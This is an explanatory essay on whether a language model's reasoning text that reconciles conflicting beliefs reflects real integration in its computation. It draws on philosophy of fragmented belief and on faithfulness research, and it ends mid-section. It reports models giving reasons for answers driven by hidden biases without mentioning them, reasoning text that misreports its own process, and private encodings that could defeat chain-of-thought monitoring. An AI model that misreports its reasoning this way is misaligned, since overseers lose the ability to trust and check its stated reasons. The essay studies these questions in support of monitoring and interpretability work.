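# Does reasoning text that reconciles a language model's beliefs show real integration in its computation?

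## Fragmented beliefs, reasoning text and three ways the same text could arise

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Most current models can write out a series of steps before they answer, called chain of thought or reasoning text. These steps often look like a person thinking something through. The model states one thing it has learned, then another, says that the two conflict, and gives an answer that takes account of both. The same text could arise in three ways. The model may have combined the two pieces of information only through the written steps. The network may have combined them internally before writing, in which case the text reports what it had already done. Or one piece may have determined the answer alone, and the model added the other to the text afterwards without it affecting the answer.

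All of this assumes that a mind or network can hold information without combining it. Philosophers call this fragmented belief. An agent with fragmented beliefs can use some of its information for certain purposes or questions but not for others, so parts of that information can go uncombined or contradict each other. A fragment is one body of information that guides the agent under a given range of conditions. Readers who find "belief" too strong a word for a language model can read "information" instead. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021), which is about human minds, suggests the same substitution for readers with a stricter notion of belief.

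### Lewis on Nassau Street

The standard example of fragmented beliefs comes from *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis reports that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Even with the 20-degree margin he allowed each belief, the three can't all be true. A street within 20 degrees of east-west and a railroad within 20 degrees of north-south must be at least 50 degrees apart, so they can't be within 20 degrees of parallel.

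In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, yet Lewis didn't believe everything. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments. One fragment contained the east-west belief, another contained the north-south belief, and both contained the parallel belief. He drew on different fragments in different situations, and never on all of them at once. Each of the three sentences was therefore true according to his beliefs, but their conjunction was not, because no single fragment contained all three. When beliefs are fragmented in this way, the inference from "A" and "B" to "A and B" can fail.

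When the fragmentation healed, Lewis came to think that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast-southwest. That direction is 45 degrees from each of his old bearings, more than the 20 degrees of slack allows, so he gave up both bearings and kept only the belief that the lines were parallel. Neither fragment had contained the new answer. Lewis doesn't say whether he drew a map, talked it over or just noticed the conflict.

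Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* gives an example of behavior that would justify describing someone this way. When asked which way is north, this Lewis points at right angles to Nassau Street if he is walking along it, and along the tracks if he is on the train. In both places he says that the street and the tracks are parallel. He acts as if he had two maps, each consistent, and used one on the street and the other on the train. He never acts as if Princeton were geometrically impossible, and it's hard to say what acting that way would involve. Egan therefore thinks it doesn't help to credit him with a single inconsistent map.

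### Stalnaker on failing to draw consequences

Fragments can explain missed conclusions as well as contradictions. In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker used them to explain how a person can have all the premises and miss the conclusion, which his own theory of belief seemed to rule out. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a later article, describes the problem. On Stalnaker's theory, a belief state is a set B of possible worlds, the complete ways things might be that the agent has not excluded. The agent believes a proposition p when p is true in every world in B. If we treat p as the set of worlds where it is true, this means that B ⊆ p. If p entails q, then p ⊆ q, so B ⊆ q and the agent believes q even if she has never considered it. For example, the theory implies that anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem.

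Stalnaker's solution was to let a person have more than one belief state at once, each coherent and each guiding the person in a different range of situations. Suppose B₁ contains the information that p and B₂ the information that if p then q. Neither set lies inside q, but their intersection, B₁ ∩ B₂, does. The person concludes that q only when something leads them to combine the two states.

Fragmentation may not explain every failure of reasoning. Schwarz's 2004 blog post *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* describes a bad chess player who takes both the rules and the position into account but still picks the worse move because he can't work out what follows from them. The fragmentation account would wrongly imply that he had left one of them out, since together they entail that another move was better. Schwarz adds that if every calculation unified two parts of a mind, nearly every mathematical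 belief would need a compartment to itself.

That seems right, and it limits what can count as evidence about language models. Much reasoning text is routine working-out, such as carrying digits in a multiplication or following a line of chess moves. An experiment may show that such text affects the answer without showing anything about fragmented beliefs.

### Access tables, and a word ending in MT

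*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) formalizes the idea. One of its examples is the puzzle of whether any English word ends in the letters MT.

Most people struggle to think of an English word that ends in MT. Searching by the last two letters doesn't help much, since hardly anyone remembers words by their endings. It works better to run through verbs with an odd past tense (burn, burnt; lean, leant), which eventually leads to "dreamt". Elga and Rayo ask why this takes any effort, given that the reader already knew that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it, and wouldn't have been surprised to hear that it ends in MT. The reader had the information but couldn't readily retrieve it in response to the question. They compare a telephone book with a reverse telephone book, which has the same listings sorted by number. The ordinary book contains all the same information,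 but it is close to useless for finding out who has a given number.

So a list of what an agent knows isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. One has to add when each item is available, and an access table does this by pairing conditions with information. Lewis's old state of mind, with the behavior Egan gives him, comes out like this:

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Walking on Nassau Street | Street and railroad both run east-west |
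| Riding the train | Street and railroad both run north-south |

The left-hand column matters as much as the right. Egan imagines a counterpart of Lewis who has the same two maps but uses each where Lewis would use the other. A list of fragments alone would describe both men, even though they would point in different directions in the same situation. A right-hand entry can also be blank. Elga and Rayo's character Jack can give Beatrice Ogden's apartment number when he hears her name, but can't give her name when he hears the number.

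In a later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) put a probability function in each row. A solver stuck on the crossword entry "_ _ _ _ M T" has one row for when the word "dreamt" is on her mind and another for when it isn't. The function in the first row gives high probability to the worlds where the word has that spelling, and the function in the second gives them low probability. Each function is coherent on its own. In condition c, the solver should do whatever has the highest expected utility according to P_c, the function in that row. On this view, thinking moves an agent from row to row, and as her attention shifts, she gains access to new batches of obvious information. Elga and Rayo hold that ordinary rationality often calls for trains of thought that leave the mind more unified.

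Access tables are convenient for language models because Elga and Rayo stay neutral about mechanism. The rows needn't match any parts of the brain, and two creatures with quite different insides could share a table. One can therefore draw up a table for a model from its answers to differently worded prompts, without first settling how the network stores anything. The rows mustn't be too fine, or the table becomes a list of the behavior it was supposed to explain. A table also doesn't show when information came together. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether it was already in a warehouse or was printed that minute. That difference does matter to anyone asking where a model combines its beliefs, and they have to look for it in the model's computation.

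### How a transformer reads its own text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text in the following way.

1. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers.
2. The lists pass up through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new list at every token position. These numbers are the model's activations. An operation called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it, never on those after, and further operations transform what the position holds.
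3. At the top of the stack, the activations at the last position give a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one.
4. The chosen token goes onto the end of the text, and the model runs again with that token as new input at the bottom layer.

Within one run, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and at some position it works out at layer 60 that the street and the railroad can't be at right angles. Later positions can pick up that result through attention, but only from layer 61 on. If the next step depends on something the network does at layer 20, such as looking up a fact, the unwritten result arrives too late to help. Writing the result down as a word can carry it to the next step, because the word enters at the first layer and all 80 layers can use it.

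Written reasoning steps can convey only a small part of the computation that produced them. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers per layer. The model also passes information forward without the text, because computation at later positions can use the activations at earlier ones directly.

Written text also changes what Elga and Rayo call the condition the model is in. Once the sentence "the railroad runs north-south" appears, the model can use information about the railroad at the next step, just as mentioning "dreamt" lets someone solve the crossword. This doesn't show that a particular piece of reasoning text had such an effect. The layers that can read a written result may also be able to combine two facts in a single run without writing anything, and a sentence can appear in the text without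 affecting anything that comes later.

### Combining facts and settling conflicts

From here on, "integration" covers two cases. In the first, two or more fragments jointly determine a conclusion that none of them would have produced alone. In the second, fragments contradict each other, and weighing them settles the conflict. Stalnaker's problem was an example of the first and Lewis's muddle of the second. The two cases affect behavior very differently.

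Egan gives an everyday example of someone failing to combine facts he knows. The power goes out while a man is watching a film, so he goes upstairs to check his email on the computer instead. He knows that the computer needs electricity and that the whole house has lost power, but he doesn't put the two together until the computer won't turn on.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses at length a machine of Stalnaker's that is a minimal example of such cases. The machine takes in two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together, A and B contain enough information to determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on it until someone adds a component C, which takes in both results and signals whether they differ. Neither result alone helps determine whether the sum is odd or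 even, so if the machine always gets this right, it must contain C. Likewise, if a language model reliably answers a question that needs two facts, that is already fair evidence that it combined them, as long as it hasn't memorized the answer or found a shortcut to it.

Evidence is harder to get from conflicts. In Stalnaker's notation, complementary fragments have an overlap smaller than either of them, and the conclusion follows from that overlap. Contradictory fragments have no overlap, B₁ ∩ B₂ = ∅. No world fits both of Lewis's maps, so he had to give up at least one belief. Egan calls the repair defragmentation, and thinks a sensible version checks the evidence behind each belief and drops the one with less support, though Lewis ended up dropping two.

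An observer cannot tell from the output whether a model weighed its contradictory beliefs, because each fragment supplies a complete answer without the other. Suppose a model writes a paragraph weighing east-west against north-south and concludes east-west. The fragment containing east-west would have produced the same answer without any weighing. The two cases differ in whether the answer would have changed if the losing belief had been different or better supported. If it would have, the losing belief played a part in the decision.

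### One trace, three histories

Here is an invented piece of reasoning text. Someone has asked a model which way Nassau Street runs, and before answering the model writes:

> Nassau Street runs roughly east-west, and the railroad near it runs roughly north-south. But they are roughly parallel, so those directions can't both be right. Each may be a loose description of a diagonal line, in which case both run northeast-southwest.

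It then answers "northeast-southwest". At least three causal processes could have produced those words. Separating them helps sort the evidence, but nobody has shown that real models fit neatly into these categories.

Suppose first that the fragments were joined in the text. The question activates only the street fragment, and if the model had answered immediately, it would have said "east-west". Writing about the street leads the model to write about the railroad, which activates the other fragment. The text now contains both bearings and the belief that the lines are parallel. Computation at later positions can use all three, and the conflict appears for the first time. The model reaches the diagonal answer by using what it has written. Without the sentence about the railroad, it would have stayed with east-west. The text plays the role of Stalnaker's component C.

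The model could also write the same words after it has already joined the fragments. While it processes the question, its layers draw on both fragments, and the activations already favor "northeast-southwest" when the first word of reasoning appears. In this case, Component C is inside the network. The text may be a fairly accurate account of how the fragments were joined, but the answer no longer depends on it.

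The model may also never have joined the fragments. Suppose its training data included a gazetteer entry stating that Nassau Street runs northeast to southwest. The question leads the model to recall that entry, which determines the answer. The model then writes the kind of paragraph that usually comes before an answer, using the east-west and north-south descriptions it has also stored, but these don't affect the result. This explanation needs the gazetteer entry only because the answer is a compromise. If the reasoning text had ended with "so it must be east-west after all", the fragment describing the street as east-west could have determined the answer alone.

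An experimenter has several ways to pry these histories apart. One is to cut the reasoning off at a chosen point and make the model answer at once, which gives its forced answer at that point. Another is to alter a written sentence and let the model carry on from there. It is also possible, though harder, to change what the model has stored about the railroad and then ask the question afresh. For the Nassau Street trace, idealized, the results would be:

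| History | Forced answer before any reasoning | Altering the written railroad sentence | Changing the stored railroad belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in the text | East-west | Can change the answer | Can change the answer |
| Joined before the text | Northeast-southwest | No effect | Can change the answer |
| Never joined | Northeast-southwest | No effect | No effect |

The lower two rows differ only in the last column. If the forced answer before any reasoning is already "northeast-southwest", this shows only that the text didn't join the fragments. That result fits equally well with a network that combined both fragments before writing and one that looked up a single entry. If each history starts with a probability of one third, the early answer rules out "joined in the text" and leaves the other two at one half each. The probability that integration took place somewhere falls from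 two thirds to one half, but only because one history was ruled out. The early answer doesn't favor "never joined" over "joined before the text", so timing evidence alone can't show that integration was absent.

The term post-hoc rationalization makes this easy to miss. It means reasoning text written in support of an answer that was settled before the text. By that definition, the paragraph is post hoc in both of the lower rows. Its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the process that produced the answer, can still differ between them. The paragraph describes weighing the two bearings against each other, which is fairly faithful if the network did weigh them before the text was written, and false if the network looked up a gazetteer entry instead.

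An answer that arrives late is also inconclusive evidence of integration. Suppose the forced answer is "east-west" at the start and switches to "northeast-southwest" halfway through. The text may have led the model to combine two fragments. But an incidental word in the text could just as well have triggered retrieval of the gazetteer entry, which then determined the answer alone. In that case, the model replaced one fragment with another without weighing one against the other. Real traces can also be mixed, with the model working out one step in the text and settling the next before writing it.

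## Four views on where beliefs are brought together

People who disagree about reasoning text mostly disagree about which of the three histories is the usual one. Each side has an argument, based on how transformers work or how developers train them, that doesn't depend on any particular experiment. A fourth position comes from the philosophers of fragmented belief, who care less about where two beliefs come together than about what the agent can do with them afterwards. Most of these authors were thinking about mathematics problems or about catching a model that misbehaves, and hardly any had a model's contradictory beliefs in mind, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to the Nassau Street case.

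### The text does the joining

Reasoning text can serve as working memory, where a model keeps intermediate results for later use. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argues that a transformer can't solve hard enough problems without it. Only a written token can carry a result back to the bottom layer, so a long enough series of steps, each needing the one before, must go through the text somewhere. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, since a model may also write out steps when it doesn't need to.

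To make "long enough" precise, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrowed a measure from complexity theory. Take the job of adding eight numbers. It involves seven additions, but helpers working in parallel can finish in three rounds, adding four pairs, then two, then one. The job has a depth of three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a whole network the same way, as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. If f is the function that the network computes, then

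Depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C.

The circuits must also be of reasonable size, because otherwise an enormous table listing the answer for every possible input could replace a long calculation. Similarly, a model that has memorized the answer to a hard problem doesn't need to work it out. Opaque serial depth is the same quantity measured between points that a person can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens.

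For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the ceiling on the steps one run can do in series at 4,490 in the smallest version they analyzed and 11,662 in the largest. In the smallest model the ceiling is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps. When the model writes a result down and reads it back, it starts a new run with the full depth available again. Complexity theory gives some reason to think that the ceiling matters. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, and the problems they can't solve include planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

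All this depends on the architecture. A model that fed its activations back into its bottom layer, in place of a token, could run long chains of steps that nobody could read. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that opaque serial depth has grown slowly in models with published weights, roughly in line with the number of layers. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So the premise still holds for standard transformers, but it might not hold for designs that reason in activations.

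Korbak and colleagues hold this view outright for sufficiently difficult tasks, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalize it. Neither group claims that a model must write to bring two beliefs together, and the depth argument doesn't show that it must. Lewis's muddle involves comparing two bearings. Retrieving a fact takes up many of the steps in a run, and the published step counts are upper bounds, but a run with an upper bound in the thousands plausibly has room for that comparison.

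Retrieval offers a stronger argument for the view that the text joins fragmented beliefs. A network can't combine a belief with others if it hasn't retrieved it, no matter how many layers it has, and a word in the text may trigger that retrieval.

Another objection comes from people who agree that the model uses the tokens to reach its answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical person alone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would soon start writing down intermediate results, perhaps in a private shorthand, and would do a good deal of thinking that they never wrote down. An outsider reading the board could easily misunderstand how the person solved the problem.

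Levy and colleagues illustrate private meaning with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 uses each number to compute the next. Another program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, subtracting 10 from each number it reads back and from the last number before reporting it. It would work equally well but mislead anyone who took the written numbers literally. Similarly, a sentence about reconsidering two bearings might help a model reach its answer through something other than the sentence's English meaning.

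Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could use words in unusual senses in its reasoning text. They think this mostly doesn't happen, because models first learn to use words by predicting human writing and so tend to use them in reasoning much as people do. This argument gets weaker as developers train more heavily on whether the final answer is right, since that training doesn't directly reward keeping the words' ordinary meanings.

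### The network joins them first

If a model can compare two beliefs in one run, it may do so before it writes a word. The clearest advocate of this view is Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*. Wang separates three things that usually change together when a model reasons at length: the content of the written steps, the path its activations take, and the amount of computation. He argues that reasoning consists mainly of the path of the activations. In his view, the text is a partial interface, which sometimes reflects what the network has already computed and sometimes influences what it computes next.

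Wang offers this as a default working hypothesis for ordinary settings. He exempts tasks designed so that success depends on the written steps, such as when a separate program carries out a plan the model wrote. He also allows that, in searches through many possible solutions, the amount of computation may matter more than its form.

A word can carry much less information than the activations behind it, which gives some support to the view that a model joins beliefs silently. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a list of 2,560 activations can carry about 2,700 times as much as a word. This compares capacities, and a model may use only a fraction of what its activations can carry. Still, weighing two beliefs requires keeping track of how well supported each one is. Words like "roughly" and "probably" record this only coarsely, while activations could record degrees of support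 for both beliefs at once.

Networks do many things at once, while prose has to put them in order. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use the example of 24 ÷ 3. The text may describe counting how many times 3 goes into 24, while different components of the network may be simultaneously recalling the answer as a stored fact, recognizing an entry in the table for 8 and doing the division. A step-by-step account can describe at most one of these routes. Barez and colleagues use this to argue against trusting the text, but it also suggests how a network could integrate beliefs without doing so in the text. Two fragments might each raise the probability of their own answer, and the network's output would depend on their combined effect. A paragraph that considers one bearing, then notices the other, then finds a compromise would be presenting parallel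 processes as a series of steps.

Hidden computation and written reasoning steps have different strengths. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that hidden computation is efficient for work that can be done in parallel, while written steps make a kind of randomized approximate counting possible.

Other researchers provide evidence for silent joining but don't hold the view themselves. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare what they can read from a model's activations with what its text has revealed so far, and conclude that the relation depends on how hard the question is. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) track the answers a model gives when forced to answer at different points in its reasoning. But as with the Nassau Street trace, an answer that settles early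 is as consistent with mere narration as with silent joining.

Silent joining is difficult mainly because the network's layers run in a fixed order. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates this with the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". The network has to find John Lennon before it can look up his wife. If it looks up performers around layer 20 and spouses around layer 10, it finds the name only after passing the layers that could have used it. If facts were stored at random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and somewhat more often where a network stores the same fact twice. Writing down "John Lennon" avoids the problem.

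That is a serious objection to the silent combination of linked facts, but it is weaker for conflicts. A network can look up either of Lewis's bearings without first finding the other, so it could retrieve both in the same few layers. Silent joining may therefore be more plausible for contradictory beliefs than for complementary ones. But when beliefs conflict, it is also hardest to tell from the answer whether the network weighed them.

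### The text narrates

The idea that reasoning text might be a story told after the fact owes much to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions, as Barez and colleagues recount. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. When the favored option was wrong, the models still wrote detailed reasons for it and never mentioned the pattern.

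The pattern in the answer letters was no evidence that an option was correct, yet the models gave reasons for whichever option it favored. If a habit about letters can determine a model's answer, so that the model's text only justifies it, a stored belief presumably can too. A model that favors "east-west" could write a thoughtful paragraph about why the north-south evidence is weaker, when it would have argued the opposite if it had favored "north-south".

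This is unsurprising because models learn from human writing, in which arguments generally lead up to their conclusions whether or not the author reached them that way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that evaluations of chain of thought check the answer, and that a model can reach the answer without following the reasoning it wrote. The paper also takes up Šekrst's argument that people read text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process, although nothing in the training justifies this.

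Models can write reasoning to fit an answer they have been given. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model receives a question and a fixed answer, then writes reasoning that leads from the question to the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes attempts to make this reasoning depend less on the supplied answer. One attempt, instructing the model to ignore the answer, increased the dependence. This ability doesn't show that models also work backwards from an answer when nobody has supplied one.

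Barez and colleagues set out conditions for a faithful reasoning text. Its steps must affect the conclusion (causal relevance), the conclusion must depend on those steps (causal dependence), and the text must include every critical cause (completeness). They add soundness, meaning that the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, but they don't strictly require it because a model's actual reasoning may be bad.

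Their example is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimeters. The model works out a hypotenuse of 13 and a perimeter of 30. If the prompt also includes the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model may go through the same steps, copy 32 into the last line, and give that as its answer without mentioning the hint. The steps about Pythagoras are correct, but they didn't produce 32. A reconciliation of the two bearings could likewise use correct geometry that didn't produce the model's answer, so checking whether the written argument is sound won't show whether it affected the answer.

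Few people, if any, seem to think reasoning text is always unfaithful. Barez and colleagues come closest. They call unfaithfulness systematic, but they also think people should judge it task by task, and allow that on complex problems the text may be part of the computation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) likewise separates chain of thought that takes part in the computation from chain of thought that rationalizes, and treats both as real possibilities.

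The training argument also doesn't apply in every case. Korbak and colleagues note that when a user prompts an ordinary model to think aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look good as the rest of its output. Developers of reasoning models often leave the reasoning text ungraded and reward only the final answer. This training favors text that helps the model get the answer right, which is a reason to expect some of the text to contribute to the answer. That reason doesn't hold for questions the model could have answered without the text.

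A further objection is that narration doesn't stay mere narration, because the model reads it. Levy and colleagues write each step of generation as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where Sₖ is all the text so far, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Whatever M does next, it does on the basis of that text. Even the activations it reuses from earlier positions come from those tokens. Levy and colleagues therefore regard the tokens as a state that makes further work possible. A log of past work would be something else, and the same state could have come about in many ways.

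Suppose the model answered "northeast-southwest" for Nassau Street because of a gazetteer entry, and its paragraph about the two bearings had no effect on that answer. The user then asks which way the railroad runs. The gazetteer had no entry for the railroad, and the railroad fragment alone would lead the model to answer "north-south". But the model's context now includes its own sentence stating that both lines run diagonally, so it may well answer "northeast-southwest". In that case, the paragraph has joined the fragments for the second answer even though it played no part in the first.

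This doesn't make the paragraph a true account of the first answer. The effect isn't guaranteed either, since later computation may not use what the model has written, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) cautions. But if the text didn't produce this answer, it doesn't necessarily follow that the text does nothing. An experimenter who looks only at the answer immediately after the text can therefore miss integration that shows up one question later.

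### Integration as availability

Egan imagines a character, Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*. But when asked whether the name was Gretl, she answers "Yes, of course." Both questions call for the same information. If she could answer both a week later, it would be natural to say, without scanning her brain, that she had a better grasp of the fact.

On the dispositional view, two beliefs are integrated to the extent that the agent can use them together for different purposes. When and where the beliefs are brought together are details of how the agent came to be able to do this. Elga and Rayo's access table fits this view well, since integration then means that the joint conclusion appears in more rows.

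Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends a similarly demanding idea of belief. Schwitzgebel would not say that someone fully believes an egalitarian view if they sincerely affirm it but are slower to see brilliance in a woman than in a man. They may be in an in-between state. A model seems to be in a similar state if it writes a flawless reconciliation but gives directions by the old east-west map in the next conversation. On this view, a model has integrated its beliefs if it gives compatible answers in every context, whether or not it has written about them.

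Egan, Elga and Rayo, and Schwitzgebel defend views about people in these works, and extending those views to reasoning text is a further step. That step needs a distinction between standing beliefs and current judgments, which Chalmers (2025) draws in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A person has a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. In a neural network, a standing belief would lie in the weights, the numbers that training fixes, and a current judgment would lie in the activations. A conclusion reached halfway through a piece of reasoning is a current judgment, and in ordinary use writing it down doesn't change the weights. Someone who holds the dispositional view therefore has to ask whether the model would reach the same conclusion again from a different starting point.

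In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes the behavior it is supposed to explain. He considers a law that a defender of fragmentation might propose: if you believe that p, then whenever the fragment containing p is active, you are disposed to reason and act as if p were true. The law's content depends on what "active" means, and as far as Norby can see, it means only that the fragment is guiding what you do. The law then amounts to this: when you are disposed to act as if p, you are disposed to act as if p.

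One could instead list the conditions under which people retrieve their beliefs, such as recent use or a helpful cue. We could then predict what people retrieve from the list alone, and the fragments would add nothing. The fragments also don't seem to match any division that psychologists have found. A picture of an octopus can remind someone of what they know about octopuses without bringing to mind their ideas about spiders, even though a single memory system stores both.

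A weaker law would be that someone who believes p will act as if p in some circumstances. Norby replies that this doesn't distinguish belief from other attitudes. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole my hat, I may talk for a while as though the tooth were gold, just to keep the conversation moving, although I know it isn't. This worry is especially serious for language models, because much of what they do is go along with things. A model writing a story set in a Princeton where Nassau Street runs north-south will act on that throughout the story. An access table built from its answers would contain a row for the story, with nothing to mark it as fiction.

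Norby seems right about "active", but the charge of triviality is too strong. Elga and Rayo require each row of the table to be coherent, so a row can be wrong. Suppose Lewis, standing on Nassau Street, points at right angles to it when someone asks for north. If his row is coherent, he should also expect the sun to rise at one end of the street, even though nobody has asked him about that. If he looks for it over the rooftops opposite, the row is wrong. Likewise, a model's answers to a few prompts of one kind should predict its answers to prompts of other kinds.

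The dispositional view can define integration without settling where it happens, but the table doesn't predict when two rows will merge. To predict that, the view must settle where integration happens by identifying what leads a model to use both fragments together. It might be a written sentence, or wording in the question that brings up both fragments without any writing.

### What each view predicts

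Researchers have six main ways to test these views. They can cut the reasoning short and force an answer. They can read the model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to pick out a given piece of information. They can forbid reasoning text. They can replace it with filler tokens, such as rows of dots, that take up space but have no content. They can ask the model a question on which its beliefs contradict each other. And they can start a new conversation to see what remains without the earlier text.

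Wang sensibly proposes that a result from such a test should count only if the rival views would have predicted different results. The filler test also introduces an explanation that competes with all four views, which is that extra tokens might help simply by allowing more computation, whatever they contain. Filler is of limited help to silent joining, because dots give the network more positions to work at in parallel but add almost nothing to the number of steps it can take in a row.

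The table below shows what a pure version of each view predicts for a question that needs two fragments. The dispositional column has no firm predictions in the first four rows because those tests concern how the model reached its answer, and the dispositional view makes firm predictions only about whether the information is available in other conditions.

| Test | The text joins | The network joins first | The text narrates | Integration is availability |
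|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text cut short | Answer follows one fragment until the text has brought in the other | Joint answer from the start | Final answer from the start, fixed by one fragment | No fixed prediction; each cut is one more condition to record |
| Internal states read | Joint conclusion appears only after the words that combine the fragments | Both fragments and the joint conclusion appear before the text | Final answer appears early; changing the other fragment has no effect on it | A reading matters only if the information also guides behavior |
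| Text forbidden | Model fails unless it has memorized the answer | Model mostly succeeds | Same answer as with text | Failure shows limited availability, not absence |
| Text replaced by filler | No better than no text | As good as no text, perhaps better | Same answer as with text | No fixed prediction |
| Beliefs contradict | Changing what the text states about either belief can change the outcome | Outcome depends on the support for both beliefs, even if the text mentions one | The favored belief fixes the outcome, and the text defends it | Settled only if differently worded questions get compatible answers |
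| Context ends | Joint conclusion is lost until the model writes it out again | Network can repeat the joining silently when a question brings up both fragments | The favored fragment fixes the answer again | If the old conflict returns, the beliefs were never fully integrated |

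## Whether the answer is already available before the reasoning is finished

The simplest of these tests is to cut a model's reasoning short and see what it answers. Researchers call this truncation or early answering. It works as follows:

1. Let the model reason to the end and answer as usual, then split its reasoning text into sentences R₁, R₂, ..., Rₙ.
2. Go back to the bare question, add a phrase such as "The final answer is", and record what the model fills in. This forced answer is A₀.
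3. Do the same with only R₁ in place, which gives A₁, then with R₁ and R₂, which gives A₂, and so on up to Aₙ, which follows the whole text.

The list A₀, A₁, ..., Aₙ is the answer trajectory. If every answer in it is the same, the text never changed the forced answer. If the answer changes late, it depended on something that became available only after the model had written part of the text.

### Early answering and inserted mistakes

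The test comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged about four sentences. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option.

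The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra collection, but less than 10% of the time on three collections of school science questions. The gain in accuracy was a poor predictor of how often answers changed. On logic questions from China's civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet it changed answers more often than on any collection except algebra.

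In a second test, Lanham and colleagues put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and had the model write the rest again. In the television question, they changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written number clearly affected the answer here. The eight tasks ranked in almost the same order on both tests.

Inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning gives results that are harder to interpret if the later sentences are left unchanged, because the last one often states the answer, which the model can copy. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the final third of arithmetic solutions and gave them to a small model to read. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with an answer line, but by 4 when Garcia removed that line and kept the reasoning. Small models also tended to copy a wrong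 answer line that followed correct reasoning, while a model with 32 billion parameters did so about 1% of the time. Lanham and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by having the model rewrite everything after the mistake. Garcia also tested small models while they wrote their own solutions, and found that they had settled on the answer early in under 5% of cases.

Lanham and colleagues also compared how often models of different sizes gave different answers without reasoning (A₀) and with it (Aₙ). On seven of the eight collections, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often in larger models and on easier sums. They took this as a sign that more capable models write less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

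Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models and partly reproduced the trend. They also noticed that a weak model may give the same answer twice only because it likes the letter A. To correct for this, they divided one rate by another:

corrected rate = (share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning) ÷ (share with the same letter after shuffling the options)

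This correction removed much of the apparent unfaithfulness in small models. But the corrected rate also rose with accuracy, which accounted for about three quarters of its variation (R² = 0.74), so Bentham and colleagues doubted that it measured faithfulness. The rate probably rises with accuracy because a model that can answer a question without written reasoning gives the same answer with or without it. Consistent with this, *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same mostly where the model had a strong initial belief, and that unfaithful text was more common where the belief was weak.

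### Measuring the last switch

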